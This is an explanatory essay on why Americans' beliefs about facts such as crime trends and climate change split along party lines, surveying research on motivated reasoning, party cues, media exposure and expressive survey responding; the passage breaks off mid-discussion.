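# Why disputes over facts become partisan, and what that does to the weighing of evidence

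## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Supporters of different political parties often disagree about facts as well as policy. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats tend to answer differently when pollsters ask whether human activity is warming the planet, whether crime is rising, whether there was large-scale fraud in the 2020 presidential election, or how the COVID-19 pandemic began. For about half a century, psychologists and political scientists have studied why people who could look at the same evidence reach different conclusions, and how much of the difference comes from attachment to a party. A contested factual claim is one that is true or false whatever anyone's values, but on which political groups disagree. The party gap on that claim is the difference between the share of one party's supporters who accept it and the share of the other's who do.

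Crime is a large example. In October 2024 the polling firm Gallup asked Americans whether there was more crime in the country than a year earlier. In Gallup's *Smaller Majorities Say Crime In U.S. Is Serious, Increasing*, 90% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought there was. That 61-point gap was the widest in a series that goes back to 1989. The newest federal statistics at the time covered 2023 and were mixed. The FBI, which compiles the crimes that police forces record, reported a decrease, while the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which surveys the public about crimes they have suffered, reported no change. The FBI's 2024 figures, published the following summer, showed that violent crime had fallen by 4.5% and property crime by 8%, according to the Associated Press' *Violent crime in the US dropped 4.5% last year, FBI data shows* (2025).

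By then Donald Trump, a Republican, had replaced Joe Biden, a Democrat, as president. Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) reports that the share of Republicans who saw crime rising fell by 36 points in a year, while the share of Democrats rose. In Gallup's latest poll, in November 2026, 35% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats saw crime rising, according to crime analyst Jeff Asher's *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (2026). The gap between the parties had shrunk to 10 points and reversed.

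Crime kept falling. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports that violent crime fell 9.3% in 2025 and property crime 12.4%, and the preliminary count for the first half of 2026 shows a further fall of 10.6% in violent crime. CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026) reports that the rate of violent victimization in the federal survey of victims also fell, by about 25%. So Republicans moved towards the evidence after 2024, while Democrats moved away from it. The steeper fall in crime may explain some of the Republican change, but it cannot explain the 16-point rise in the share of Democrats who said crime had gone up. The pattern extends beyond the last two presidents. Asher found that in 27 of the last 32 years in which Gallup asked, supporters of the president's party were less likely than supporters of the other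 party to say that crime had gone up.

This is puzzling because nobody can observe a national crime rate from their own street, so everyone depends on published numbers, which are free to read. Some people may reasonably expect a president of their own party to bring crime down, but by late 2026 they could check that expectation against figures. Asher raises the complication that Gallup leaves "crime" undefined, so one person may have car break-ins in mind and another murder. For 2025 the choice makes little difference, since all seven of the offences for which the FBI publishes national estimates declined.

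Other party gaps hardly change. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) found that in March 2026, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, which is the view of almost all climate scientists. That gap is 54 points, and it has been at least 46 points in all of the Center's surveys since 2016. The gap is wider among people with more education. Among Democrats, 90% of those with a postgraduate degree gave this answer, compared with 63% of those with a high school diploma or less, while among Republicans the share was about one in five at every level of education.

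### Questions of fact and questions of value

The legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, points out that Americans argue less fiercely about whether state schools should allow voluntary prayer than about whether letting people carry concealed handguns raises or lowers the murder rate. The prayer question is one of value, so two people could know everything about schools and still answer it differently because they care about different things. The handgun question is one of fact. Its answer may be hard to find, but it doesn't depend on what anyone cares about, and Kahan writes that only evidence can supply it. When the evidence is thin, it is sensible to be unsure of the answer, but the question is still one of fact.

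Many survey questions mix the two. In the same 2024 poll, Gallup asked how serious a problem crime was, and 78% of Republicans but only 35% of Democrats called it extremely or very serious. This gap does not necessarily mean that anyone was mistaken, since people can agree on every crime count and still differ on how much crime a country should put up with. But whether crime rose or fell is a question of fact, so if 90% of one party and 29% of the other say that it rose, a great many people are wrong.

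People's views on disputed facts are correlated even when the facts are unrelated. A person's view on global warming predicts their view on concealed handguns, although the evidence on one has nothing to do with the evidence on the other and Kahan sees no logical reason for the connection. The same is true of views on the safety of buried nuclear waste and the deterrent effect of the death penalty. Kahan takes this as a sign that group loyalty is at work. The pattern is suggestive, but a person who gets all their news from one side would also pick up all of that side's answers, even without feeling loyal to it.

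### Party as an identity

Supporting a party can be a considered choice among policies, but it can also be part of a person's sense of who they are. *The Partisan Brain*, by the psychologists Van Bavel and Pereira (2018), bases its account of political belief on the second possibility. It draws on social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves partly through the groups they belong to. Someone may be a nurse, a Texan, a father and a Republican, and which of these matters most depends on the situation. An election campaign, for example, makes the party more important. Membership also gives people things they want, such as company, status and guidance about right and wrong. In the model, these benefits compete with the wish to be accurate, and a belief drifts from the evidence when together they matter more to the person than being right.

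Attachment to one party often comes with dislike of the other. Political scientists call this affective polarisation, and *The evolving study of political polarization*, a review of the field, describes it as the emotional, identity-based side of partisan hostility, distinct from disagreement over issues. Two neighbours can want nearly the same tax rates and still think badly of each other's party. Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A person who gives their own party 75 and the other 20 shows a difference of 55. Researchers also ask for ratings of party leaders or, as *Affective polarization in a word* recounts, how troubled people would be by different kinds of close contact with the other party's supporters. Americans' thermometer ratings of the opposing party have grown steadily colder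 over the decades. In principle, this dislike can affect how people judge factual claims. They may be slow to believe a claim that comes from people they dislike, and they may find it unpleasant to agree with those people even when the claim is well supported.

### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished between two motives, and most later work relies on this distinction. An accuracy motive is the wish to reach the true answer, whatever it is, while a directional motive is the wish to reach a particular answer.

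Wanting to be right and wanting to reach a particular answer both change how people think. Kunda reviewed experiments in which participants had no favourite answer but did have a reason to get it right, often because they expected to justify their judgement to others. They generally thought more carefully and made fewer of the common errors. In a simulated murder trial, for instance, the evidence presented first influenced their judgements of guilt less. This happened only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. Kunda inferred that the motive affects how people take information in, not merely how they present their conclusions.

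People with a directional motive also reason, but they search for memories, rules and arguments that favour the answer they want. A student who hopes to do well at university, for example, may recall past successes more readily than past failures. People don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different memories. Kunda stressed that this search has limits. People try to build a case "that would persuade a dispassionate observer", and when they cannot, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. Directional motives should therefore have the most effect where the evidence is mixed, as the crime statistics were in the autumn of 2024, and the least where it is overwhelming.

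Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) argue in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that a person can strongly want to know the truth and also strongly want a particular conclusion, so the two motives are not opposite ends of one scale. A patient waiting for a test result, for example, wants to know the truth and also hopes for good news. Motivated reasoning, in the usual narrow sense, is reasoning in which the desire for a particular conclusion, called a directional motive, has shaped the result. The motive need not be political. A coffee drinker who reads that coffee is bad for the heart has a reason to look for flaws in the study.

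Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning driven by the desire to keep one's standing in a group or one's attachment to it. Kahan expects it wherever a position on some fact has become a sign of group membership. A Republican in a conservative town who comes to believe that humans are heating the planet may lose some of their friends' respect, and so may a Democrat in a liberal university who comes to doubt that a gun law saves lives. Neither person's opinion will noticeably affect the climate or the murder rate. Kahan holds that people are unaware that they are bending their assessment of the evidence, so they are not lying.

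### Bayes' rule, and what counts as a distortion

To say that somebody weighs evidence badly, one needs a standard for weighing it well. Kahan, like many researchers in this field, takes the standard from Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how to revise an estimate in the light of new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 on a claim mean that a person thinks it four times as likely to be false as to be true, which is a probability of one in five, or 20%. This starting estimate is the person's prior. The evidence comes in as a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds after seeing the evidence, the posterior odds, are then

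posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives odds of 1 to 4 to the claim that a certain gun law lowers the murder rate, then comes across a study that found fewer murders in places with the law. Suppose also that such a study would get this result 60% of the time if the law works, and 20% of the time, through chance or a poor comparison, if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 4, a probability of three in seven, or about 43%.

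Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such laws, 20 work and 80 do not. Favourable studies appear for 12 of the 20 that work and 16 of the 80 that do not. So 12 of the 28 laws with a favourable study work, or 43%. The reader still thinks that this law probably fails. Another reader who began at 4 to 1 in favour would move to 12 to 1, or from 80% to 92%. The two still disagree, though both have responded to the study exactly as the rule requires.

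As Kahan stresses, Bayes' rule covers only how to use a likelihood ratio, not where the ratio comes from. The rule leads people towards the truth only if they base the ratio on things that bear on the truth, such as the size of the study, the choice of places to compare, and how often studies of that kind go wrong. A distortion is a likelihood ratio that depends on what someone wants to be true. For example, someone who dislikes the gun law might decide that the study covered too few places to count, give it a ratio of 1, and stay at 20%, even though they would have accepted the same number of places if the result had gone the other way.

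Because likelihood ratios multiply, a modest bias in weighing studies can greatly change a reader's conclusion, even if the reader ignores none of them. Suppose two people both start at odds of 1 to 4 and read the same ten independent studies, five favourable to the law with a ratio of 3 and five unfavourable with a ratio of one third. The studies cancel out, so an even-handed reader finishes at 20%. If the law's supporter counts the favourable studies in full but softens the unfavourable ones from one third to one half, that person finishes at about 65%. If the opponent counts the unfavourable studies in full but marks the favourable ones down from 3 to 2, that person finishes at about 3%.

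Kahan separates this from confirmation bias, in which people derive the likelihood ratio from their prior. A man convinced that humans are not changing the climate reads a report to the contrary from the National Academy of Sciences and concludes that its members do not know the subject. His existing belief is enough to produce that reaction, regardless of what he wants to be true. An observer can easily confuse the two, because a loyal partisan's existing beliefs and wishes usually agree.

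### Four possible explanations of a party gap

A party gap like the one on crime could arise in at least four ways. The most discussed is motive, where people give evidence more weight because they want its conclusion to be true. The two sides may also differ in their prior beliefs or in how much they trust a source. Someone who trusts the FBI will reasonably give its report more weight than someone who does not, and Gallup noted in 2024 that Republicans in particular rated the bureau poorly. Or the two sides may have different information, with one hearing nightly about murders in big cities while the other reads about a national decline. Finally, some respondents may give pollsters answers they don't believe to show support for their party.

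Several of these can be true of the same person, and a poll result alone cannot separate them. Psychologists had the same problem with experiments. By the 1970s, Kunda recalls, critics had argued that prior beliefs and expectations could explain every experiment that claimed to show people believing what they wished to believe. Researchers have since designed experiments that hold prior beliefs and expectations fixed while varying the motive, but Hutmacher and colleagues still list how to tell motivated reasoning from other processes among the field's open questions.

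## How a factual question comes to belong to a party

Most factual questions never divide the parties. Republicans and Democrats agree that antibiotics cure strep throat, though few could defend that answer with evidence. They learned it from doctors, relatives and friends. *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) argues that people learn most of the science they use this way. Nobody can check more than a little of it, so people become good at working out who knows what, mainly among those who share their values. Such groups usually include or know some experts, and experts of different political outlooks mostly agree about what science has found, so different groups tend to reach the same answer.

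A factual question becomes partisan when groups start to hear different answers from the people they trust. Typically, leaders on one side take a position and leaders on the other oppose it. News outlets report the question as a fight between the two sides, and partisan outlets repeat their own side's answer. Supporters who have never looked at the evidence learn what "people like us" think. The answer eventually becomes a mark of membership, and at that point Kahan expects identity-protective cognition. A question can become partisan very early, as happened with the suggestion that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Sometimes a leader introduces the claim, as Trump did with the claim of fraud in the 2020 election.

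### Two vaccines

In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Gardasil, Merck's vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that is the main cause of cervical cancer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) soon recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12, since it does nothing for people who already have the virus. Dozens of states considered requiring it for school enrollment, and over the following years all but one of them rejected the idea.

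A few years earlier, states across the country had added a vaccine against hepatitis B to the same lists with hardly any argument. Hepatitis B is also sexually transmitted and also causes cancer, in the liver. During the fight over the HPV vaccine, over 90% of American 13- and 14-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine. So preventing a sexually transmitted disease isn't enough to make a vaccine politically contentious.

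Kahan and Landrum attribute the difference mainly to two decisions by Merck. The first was to seek fast-track approval, which required Merck to show a serious risk. At that time only women were known to face one, so the application covered only women. The press was soon debating whether a vaccine for schoolgirls would encourage promiscuity. If Merck had used the normal procedure, the FDA would probably have approved the vaccine for both sexes within about three years, as it did for males in 2009.

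Merck's second decision was to campaign for state laws requiring vaccination. Public health boards normally decide which vaccines schools require, and interest groups have little influence over these boards, so they have little reason to protest publicly. Merck paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval as long as no legislature made it compulsory. Merck also agreed to donate to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who then ordered vaccination for school entry. Reporters uncovered the donations, the Texas legislature overturned the order before any child had been vaccinated under it, and Merck ended its campaign. Religious conservatives held Perry in high regard, so supporters evidently do not always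 follow a leader they respect, although the donations may have undermined his influence.

Many parents therefore first heard about the vaccine through a quarrel between familiar opponents rather than from their child's doctor. Kahan and Landrum think this led parents who would have relied on their doctor's advice about the vaccine to judge the doctor by whether that advice matched their own group's position.

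An experiment reported in *Who fears the HPV vaccine, who doesn't, and why?* supports this account. Kahan, Braman and colleagues sorted people by cultural outlook, which overlaps with party but is not the same thing. People who valued traditional gender roles and individual choice tended to think the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, and people with egalitarian and collective values tended to think the opposite. Balanced, accurate information pushed the two groups further apart. The researchers also attributed the arguments to fictional public health experts whose values readers could guess. The groups divided more sharply when each expert argued for the side that readers with similar values already leaned towards, and the division disappeared when the experts swapped sides. Kahan adds in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that news reports of a conflict over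 the vaccine widened the gap.

The experiment is better evidence than the history, because the researchers could change who made an argument and hold other things fixed. The two vaccines differed in more than their launch. For example, hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, and its vaccine was never for girls only. The comparison therefore can't show which of Merck's decisions mattered most, or whether a quieter launch would have avoided the fight. A quiet launch also doesn't protect a vaccine permanently. After the COVID-19 vaccines arrived, liberals became more favourable to several older vaccines, including those for measles and HPV, and conservatives became less favourable to them.

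### Following the party

Elite cues are the signals that people pick up from their party's leaders and media. Tappin and Hewitt write in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* that "perhaps hundreds" of experiments have shown that such cues change people's opinions, but that little is known about how long the changes last. Almost all of this work is about policies. Someone who takes a crime figure from their party may be mistaken about a fact, which is not necessarily true of someone who backs a welfare plan because their party does.

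The best-known example is the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003), which reported four studies of students with strong political views. In the first, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives read what looked like a newspaper report about a proposed welfare programme. Half read about a programme more generous than any in the country, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance, food stamps, job training and college tuition. The other half read about a programme harsher than almost any real one, with $250 a month, partial insurance and an 18-month limit. Cohen also varied the programme's reported support in the House of Representatives, which was either 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans or the reverse.

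On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), the average ratings were as follows.

| Programme and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberal students preferred a harsh welfare programme from Democrats to a generous one from Republicans, and conservative students preferred a generous programme from Republicans to a harsh one from Democrats. Without party labels, students' ratings followed their own values. In the second study, liberals who saw no label rated the generous programme 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. The labels reversed that order, and the effect was as strong among students who said they knew a lot about welfare as among those who said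 they knew little.

The students did not think they had followed their party. In the first study, they rated the influence of the programme's details on their view at 5.71 out of 7, and that of what the typical Democrat or Republican believes at 3.25. They had still read about the programmes. In the third study, conservatives who saw party labels remembered as many details as those who did not, and listed about as many thoughts.

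Cohen's fourth study comes closest to questions of fact. Forty-nine liberal students read about a government job-training programme, and some also read that Democrats opposed it. Average support was 4.97 without that information and 3.67 with it. The report didn't specify what sort of jobs the programme would provide, and students who knew that Democrats opposed it wrote more about menial work or low pay and less about good wages or useful training. The party's position changed what students assumed about the programme as well as how they felt about it. If the same happens with a contested factual claim, two people can read the same sentence and have different facts in mind.

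These were small groups of committed students reading about invented programmes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the public. In the first two studies the report also quoted politicians from both parties, and the students might have been responding to their arguments. Cohen checked this with another 29 liberals, who saw only the percentages. Their support for the generous programme still fell from 5.20 to 4.07 when they learned that Democrats opposed it.

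Cohen was surprised to find that both parties were more persuasive when they took an unexpected position, so a generous programme did better than a harsh one if Republicans backed it. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) found something similar with speeches on immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump. They compared each recording with the same words read by an actor, and the president's voice made the message more persuasive only when it was unexpected and the listener belonged to the president's party. A leader who says what everyone expects gives supporters little new information, at least on a question already associated with a party.

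### Whether a cue blocks out argument

A party cue could be one more consideration that people add to the others, or it could stop them from taking in arguments for the other side. Party loyalty would do far more damage to the weighing of evidence in the second case.

James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus found signs of the second in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). They ran two survey experiments, one on offshore oil and gas drilling and one on a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the country as children. Participants read arguments for and against, and the researchers varied the strength of each side's arguments. Some participants saw no party positions. Others learned where the parties stood and that the parties were either fairly close together or far apart and internally united. A strong argument could persuade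 people to go against their own party's position when the parties seemed close. When the parties seemed far apart, people followed their party even if its arguments were weaker, and they were more confident in their opinions.

Ten years later, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand reached a different conclusion in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023). According to an article by Tappin and Rand for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the three researchers surveyed more than 5,000 Republicans who had voted for Trump and Democrats who had voted for Biden in 2020. The survey took place in September 2021. Each person gave an opinion on five of 24 policy issues after seeing their party leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither. Some Republicans, for instance, read that Trump supported waterboarding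 terrorism suspects, along with a message citing a Senate report that such methods seldom produce reliable intelligence.

The message had about the same effect on people who also saw their leader's position as on people who didn't. If loyalty blocked argument, the effect should have been smaller for those who saw it. The cue moved people towards their leader's position, the argument moved them away from it, and the combined effect was roughly the sum of the two. This held across issues, demographic groups and kinds of cue. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently repeated the analysis and got the same results.

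The later study deserves more weight on this point because it covered 24 issues and the earlier one only two. But the designs also differ in a way that may matter. Druckman and colleagues gave people arguments from both sides, so a loyal supporter always had some for their own side, while Tappin and colleagues gave them only the case against their leader. Outside a survey, people usually hear a leader's position along with reasons for it, and partisan media repeat those reasons for weeks. Both teams also asked about policies rather than facts. People may be more stubborn about a factual claim that has become a sign of party loyalty, or less stubborn, because facts are easier to check.

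According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about the policy. Urging people to think harder made no measurable difference, which fits Cohen's finding that students given party labels read as carefully as the others. These results suggest that party cues have much of their effect when people lack information.

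### What each side hears

Cues and arguments can only affect people who come across them. Selective exposure is the tendency to choose sources that agree with one's existing views. *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) measured it with viewing records, because people are poor at reporting what they watch. About one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Among people who vote in Republican primaries, about one in four watches that much of Fox News, the largest conservative channel. Few viewers who agree with a channel's politics also watch the other side's channels. But Broockman and Kalla argue that people can get into the habit of watching a channel for nonpolitical reasons, even if they don't fully share its slant.

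Viewing records alone cannot show how television affects beliefs, since people with strong views may seek out channels that match them. To get around this, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch the more liberal CNN. They describe the experiment in an interview, Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and almost no CNN. Of the 763 participants, 304 were offered $15 an hour to watch CNN and 459 carried on as before, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. Columbia Journalism Review (2022) reports that 92% of the participants called themselves Republicans and that participants reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week.

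The experiment ran for four weeks from 31 August 2020, in the run-up to the presidential election. The paid group watched CNN for an average of nearly six hours a week. Broockman and Kalla quizzed them on what CNN had aired, and they answered about 12 of every 15 questions correctly, so most had been watching.

CNN gave much more time to COVID-19 and the integrity of the election, while Fox gave much more to race and protests. Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel reports what helps its side and leaves out what doesn't. Fox said little about the Trump administration's failures in the pandemic, and CNN said little about its success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to establish normal relations. A viewer of either channel could believe only true things and still have a badly lopsided picture of the president's record.

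Watching CNN made the Fox viewers less likely to think that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against the virus at its rallies, and less likely to agree that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that some beliefs shifted by 6 to 7 percentage points. Ratings of Trump fell by 3 points on a feeling thermometer, but votes did not measurably change. Participants also became more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad.

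Broockman and Kalla had half expected these viewers to dismiss everything CNN told them. The viewers learned from CNN even though their opinion of it didn't improve, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans reject whatever comes from the other side. Because Trump was in office and the budget allowed only one test, the experiment covered only Fox viewers watching CNN, and it doesn't show how much CNN viewers would have learned from a month of Fox. When the payments stopped, most of the viewers went back to Fox and many of the effects faded.

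A much larger experiment on Facebook that same autumn found no such changes. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured what American users see in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For the median user, 50.4% of posts came from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% came from those with the opposite leaning. About one in five users got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

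The researchers, some of whom worked for Facebook's owner Meta, then altered the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers for three months, from late September to late December 2020. They ranked posts from like-minded sources lower, which cut those posts' share of what people saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. Posts from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and most of the remaining space went to sources with no clear leaning. Surveys after the election measured eight outcomes, including dislike of the other party, views on issues and beliefs about misconduct in the election, and none changed measurably. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the middle of the population to the 55th percentile.

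The two results conflict less than they seem to. People in the altered group saw about 50 fewer like-minded posts a day, but only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was about politics. At that rate, three or four of the missing posts would have been political. Six hours a week of cable news is far more political content. The Facebook users also kept their television, their friends and their other websites, and they clicked on or commented on a larger share of the like-minded posts that still reached them. Neither experiment could undo years of earlier exposure. Nyhan and colleagues removed like-minded posts rather than adding them, for ethical reasons, but they note that adding posts might divide people more than removing them brings people together.

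So exposure accounts for some of the party gap, but briefly changing what people watch closes only a small part of it. Broockman and Kalla found a shift of 7 points among heavy viewers, on questions that were in the news that month. That is about an eighth of the 54-point gap on the causes of climate change. If only the quarter of Republican primary voters who watch a lot of Fox moved by 7 points, the average for all Republican primary voters would move by less than 2. The long-run effect could well be larger, because viewers have watched for years and pass on what they hear to people who never watch. Exposure probably matters most for recent events that one side's media hardly mention. It is a weaker explanation for the gap on climate change, where most people have heard both answers many times and the parties have stayed far apart for a decade.

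## What people gain by repeating their side's claims, and whether they believe them

Kahan argues that most people lose little by being wrong about climate change, since one person's opinion changes neither the climate nor the law. But they can lose a good deal, he argues, if they accept the other party's answer.

In an interview published by The Narwhal, Kahan gives the example of a barber in the 4th District of South Carolina who asks a customer to sign a petition to save the polar bears. He thinks the barber would be out of a job as quickly as Bob Inglis, the district's former Republican congressman, who lost his seat in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. The barber risks nothing comparable by being wrong about the climate. As Kahan puts it, "The cost of making a mistake on the science is zero." Inglis had also annoyed his voters in other ways, such as supporting the 2008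 bank bailout, so we can't tell from his defeat how much one unpopular belief hurts a politician.

### The payoffs

Suppose a country of 100 million voters will adopt a harmful policy if most of them accept a certain false claim. In this example, the numbers are invented and only their relative size matters. The policy would leave each voter 100 points worse off. One voter's friends also treat the claim as a sign of loyalty, so that voter would lose 5 points in goodwill by rejecting it.

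| | Most other voters reject the claim | Most other voters accept the claim |
|---|---|---|
| This voter rejects the claim | −5 | −105 |
| This voter accepts the claim | 0 | −100 |

Whatever most other voters do, this voter is 5 points better off accepting the claim. But if all voters are in the same position and accept it, each loses 100 points, when each would lose at most 5 if they all rejected it. Kahan compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more animal and together they ruin the pasture. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, describes a conflict between each person's interest in agreeing with the people close to them and everyone's shared interest in using the best available science.

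The table counts only the voter's own losses. Suppose each extra believer makes the harmful policy more likely by one chance in 100 million. A voter who accepts the claim then loses a millionth of a point on average, which is too little to include in the table. But all 100 million voters together lose 100 points, far more than the 5 that the voter saves. Someone who gave a stranger's loss even a tenth of the weight of their own would do better to reject the claim. People do make sacrifices for strangers, and it would be hard to explain why they vote if they never did. But probably few of them think their opinion about the climate affects anyone else.

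Some mistaken beliefs endanger the people who hold them or their families. A parent who wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous puts their own child at risk. If social rewards alone explained party gaps, the gaps should shrink when being wrong is this dangerous, but they don't always. Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to get vaccinated against COVID-19, although going unvaccinated could be fatal for an older person. Perhaps social pressure outweighed the danger. A simpler possibility, which doesn't depend on social rewards, is that many people believed what they had heard from sources they trusted.

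The table omits another of the barber's options, which is to accept the evidence and keep quiet. Friends can only punish a view they know about, so the argument explains why people repeat a claim, or let it pass, better than why they believe it. Kahan's answer is that people "generally process information in a way that is good for them", and so drift, without deliberately weighing the consequences, towards the views that connect them to their group. That is plausible where someone would otherwise have to pretend in front of friends for years, because it is easier to sound sincere if you are. It is less plausible for people who hardly ever talk about politics.

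The comparison with a commons is also too pessimistic in one respect. A herder gains from an extra animal whatever the other herders do, but the barber loses customers for rejecting the claim only as long as they care about it. If enough of them changed their minds together, he could reject it without losing business. A group may therefore be able to drop a false belief quite quickly if someone its members trust drops it first, even though hardly any of them would have done so alone.

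### The price of not joining in

Few researchers have directly measured the social penalty for dissent. In *Tribalism and tribulations*, Lawson and colleagues (2023) did so by following 51,537 pairs of Twitter users over two periods. Group members who did not share fake news when others in their group did had less interaction with those others over time. In a second field study and five experiments, the researchers found that people faced a greater social penalty for not sharing false stories than for not sharing other material. The penalty also helped to predict who would share a false story, even after the researchers accounted for people's party loyalty and whether they thought the story was true.

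That last result is the most useful one for Kahan's argument, because it separates the wish to fit in from belief. Some people evidently pass on stories to stay on good terms with others, whether or not they believe them. The Twitter records are weaker evidence by themselves, since two users may interact less because their interests have changed. Getting fewer replies from an online acquaintance is also a much smaller loss than a barber losing his living. But sharing a post takes a second, so even a small penalty may be enough to change whether someone does it. Users can also win attention by attacking the other party, which gives them another reason to post.

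### Arguing for the party

The philosopher Daniel Williams suggested in 2023 that partisans have a different reason to believe convenient things, because they are arguing on their party's behalf, much as a press secretary does. He was answering critics who think that differences in information, trust and prior beliefs may be enough to explain why the parties disagree about facts. Williams concedes that most of the experiments usually cited against these critics don't settle the matter, because a result that suits a reader's party usually also fits what the reader already believes. He therefore argues that his theory explains more of what researchers have observed.

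In his theory, people who identify with a party want it to win, as they would with any alliance that competes with others. This gives them a reason to argue its case, and arguing a case changes what people believe. There is good experimental evidence for that last step. In 1995 the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave students the papers from a real lawsuit over a road accident and randomly assigned each student to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side. The students then predicted what a judge would award, and could earn money for accuracy. Those on the plaintiff's side predicted larger awards. The difference was much smaller among students who learned their side only after reading the papers, so knowing their side seems to have affected how the others read them. Because the assignment was random, the two sides can't have differed much in their earlier beliefs or in whom they trusted.

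Williams's theory explains why partisans hold unpleasant beliefs, which the wish to feel good does not. In Gallup's polls, for example, the people who say that crime is rising are usually supporters of the party out of power, who would need a rise in crime to argue that the president has failed. Williams also expects partisans to give way when the facts are plain, because partisans, like press secretaries, soon become useless if they make things up. They then argue about what the facts mean. When the economy is so bad that both sides admit it, they tend to disagree about whose fault it is.

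This flexibility makes the theory hard to test, because it allows both for partisans who resist evidence and for partisans who accept it and find an excuse. As Williams acknowledges, the theory fits badly with the finding that people sometimes go out of their way to avoid the other side's arguments, which a good lawyer would want to know. The arithmetic of the payoff table is a problem here too, because one person's arguments over dinner are about as unlikely to decide an election as one person's vote. Williams replies that people bring to politics habits of mind that evolved for alliances in general. That may be right, but it is hard to check.

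Williams also asks why anyone who only wanted the truth would rely on an obviously slanted news source. He takes people's reliance on such sources as a sign that they are looking for material to use in arguments. But some viewers may simply watch out of habit, as Broockman and Kalla suggested about Fox News.

### Belief as a sign of loyalty

Party supporters may also hold a belief because of what it shows other people about them. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser has developed the idea that a belief can signal membership of a group or commitment to it, as well as serve as a guide to the world. A belief that everyone shares, such as that Paris is in France, doesn't show that someone is a committed Republican. Publicly defending a claim that outsiders find ridiculous is a stronger signal, because it lowers a person's standing with those outsiders, and few people would accept that unless they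 were committed to the group.

Signalling loyalty differs from advocacy, though one belief may serve both purposes. An advocate needs claims that people outside the party could accept, such as an accurate but carefully chosen crime statistic. Someone who wants to prove their loyalty may do better with a claim that only a loyal supporter would make. This suggests that a party's supporters will repeat plausible claims when they hope to persuade others and implausible ones when they are mainly addressing each other, a prediction worth testing.

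But people can show loyalty by repeating a claim they don't believe, and so avoid the harm of being fooled. If they do this with friends, they may also do it with pollsters, and part of the party gap in surveys may come from answers that people don't believe.

### What a partisan answer may mean

Researchers call this expressive responding. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), Malka and Adelman's review of the evidence, points out that the usual definition has two parts: the person wants to show support for their side, and their answer misrepresents what they privately think. Wanting to support one's side isn't enough, because someone can reach a conclusion out of loyalty and sincerely believe it.

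Democrats and Republicans gave different answers to factual questions even before the present hostility between the parties. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) describes a survey from 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% since 1980, but while more than 80% of strong Republicans said that it had improved, only about 30% of strong Democrats did. In 1996, under the Democrat Bill Clinton, the federal deficit was shrinking fast, and 39% of Democrats but only 25% of Republicans said that it had decreased.

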